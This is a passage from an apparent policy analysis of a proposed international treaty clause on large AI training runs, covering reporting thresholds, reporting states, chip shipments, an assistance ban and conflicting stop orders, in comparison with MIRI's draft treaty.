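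Political opposition would be a bigger obstacle than the work of reading a few dozen companies' shareholder agreements. European governments fought this kind of rule in 1982 and would want assurance that it covers only what the treaty bans, not other activities the United States opposes. The United States would have the most companies to supervise, and VOA reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the November summit. Still, an American government that wanted a treaty might prefer this paragraph to one that left supervision of its companies' foreign sites entirely to the host countries.

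> 3. Each party shall require a declaration before any run above 10^23 FLOP. The declaration shall name one reporting state, which must agree in writing. The reporting state shall be the one with the most chips in the run, unless the parties concerned choose another. Naming a reporting state does not release any other party from its duties.

Up to three governments could be responsible for a run, so inspectors need to know which one to contact. As in seabed mining, a state would have to accept this role before a run could begin. The other governments would receive copies of the declaration and could compare it with their own records.

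The reporting threshold is ten times MIRI's because a low one would produce too many reports. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which many university departments could afford, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The same chips would need more than two months to reach 10^23. The higher threshold gives less warning of medium-sized runs, which MIRI would probably object to. Companies would object to declaring their plans at all, since rivals could learn a good deal from the size and timing of a run. One lenient small state could also end up as the reporting state for half the industry. The last sentence of the clause limits the harm, because A and D would still have to prevent a banned run that the reporting state had allowed.

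> 4. The reporting state for a run keeps that role until another party accepts it in writing, and the run may not continue in a new state before then. The same rule applies to shipments of AI chips, for which the exporting party is the first reporting state.

This is the uranium rule with one change. A state that hands over a run still answers for the part that took place there.

For chips, the paragraph fills a gap in MIRI's draft. The draft requires 14 days' notice of a transfer and has both governments coordinate the routing and custody, but it leaves unclear which of them must explain a missing crate. The new paragraph would also discourage exports to states outside the treaty. Since no party could accept the chips there, the exporting state would have to account for them for as long as they worked.

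Chip exporters, above all the United States and Taiwan, would resist that. For Taiwan, MIRI suggests copying the island's nuclear safeguards arrangement. Cloud companies would object to the rule on runs because their software moves work between regions automatically. Copying a large model's checkpoint can take 19 minutes, and getting an official's signature will take longer unless governments keep an office open around the clock. In practice, most large runs would stay where they started, which would help inspectors.

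> 5. No party shall assist, encourage or induce anyone to carry out a banned run. Each party shall prohibit and punish such help, if given knowingly or recklessly, by anyone in its territory and by its nationals and companies anywhere. Help includes money, chips, model weights, staff and instructions.

This ban covers oversized training runs as well as research, and private companies as well as governments, which fixes both flaws in MIRI's Article VIII(4). The word "recklessly" covers operators that never ask what their customers are doing. The word "punish" allows Germany and other countries that do not convict companies of crimes to fine them instead.

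The list deliberately omits teaching and publishing, which MIRI includes. A ban on publishing would conflict with the US constitution's protection of free speech, and most of the world's universities would probably oppose it. The omission leaves a gap, because a company that releases a model's weights publicly helps anyone who trains the model further. Banks, investors and cloud companies would bear most of the cost of complying with this paragraph, since they would have to find out what large sums of money and large numbers of chips are for.

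> 6. If parties with duties under this clause give a company conflicting orders about a run, the company shall obey the order to stop. No party shall punish it for stopping or require it to continue. The order to stop lapses after 14 days unless the treaty's inspectors confirm that the run may be banned. A party whose order lapses shall pay for the delay.

Under this paragraph, a company would always have a lawful option, which Dresser France lacked in 1982. Stopping is the right default because a company can resume a paused run from a checkpoint but can't undo a finished one.

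A government could use the power to harass a rival's lawful projects. A fourteen-day delay would be longer than the example's whole run, and a competitor could release its own model in the meantime. The duty to pay compensation would deter some of this, though perhaps not between the United States and China, where delaying a rival by two weeks might be worth more than any likely compensation. Each would want the power but object to the other having it. MIRI's draft gives these two governments, but no others, a stronger veto, since inspectors from both must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP.

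### The example under the new clause

If A, B and D have all joined, D has a duty to stop the rented run because it is the host, B because the subsidiary is incorporated there, and A because the parent controls the subsidiary. In the remote run, A has a second duty because the engineers direct the run from A. D has no part in the local run, and B is responsible both as host and as the subsidiary's home. Government money matters only in the state-backed run, where A's own payment would violate the assistance ban.

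The results are weaker when some of the states stay out:

| States outside the treaty | Who must still act on the rented run | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| D | A and B | Fine the parent and the subsidiary; cut off money and chips |
| A | B and D | D can stop the run; B can fine the subsidiary |
| A and B | D | Stop the run |
| B and D | A | Punish the parent; cut off money and chips |
| A, B and D | Nobody, unless help comes from a party | Refuse to sell chips |

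In the second row, A could order the parent to continue, and paragraph 6 would not bind A because A never agreed to it, but D could still cut the power. In the first and fourth rows, D could still seize the data center. A's only remaining duty would then be to stop the flow of spare parts, new chips and money from its territory.
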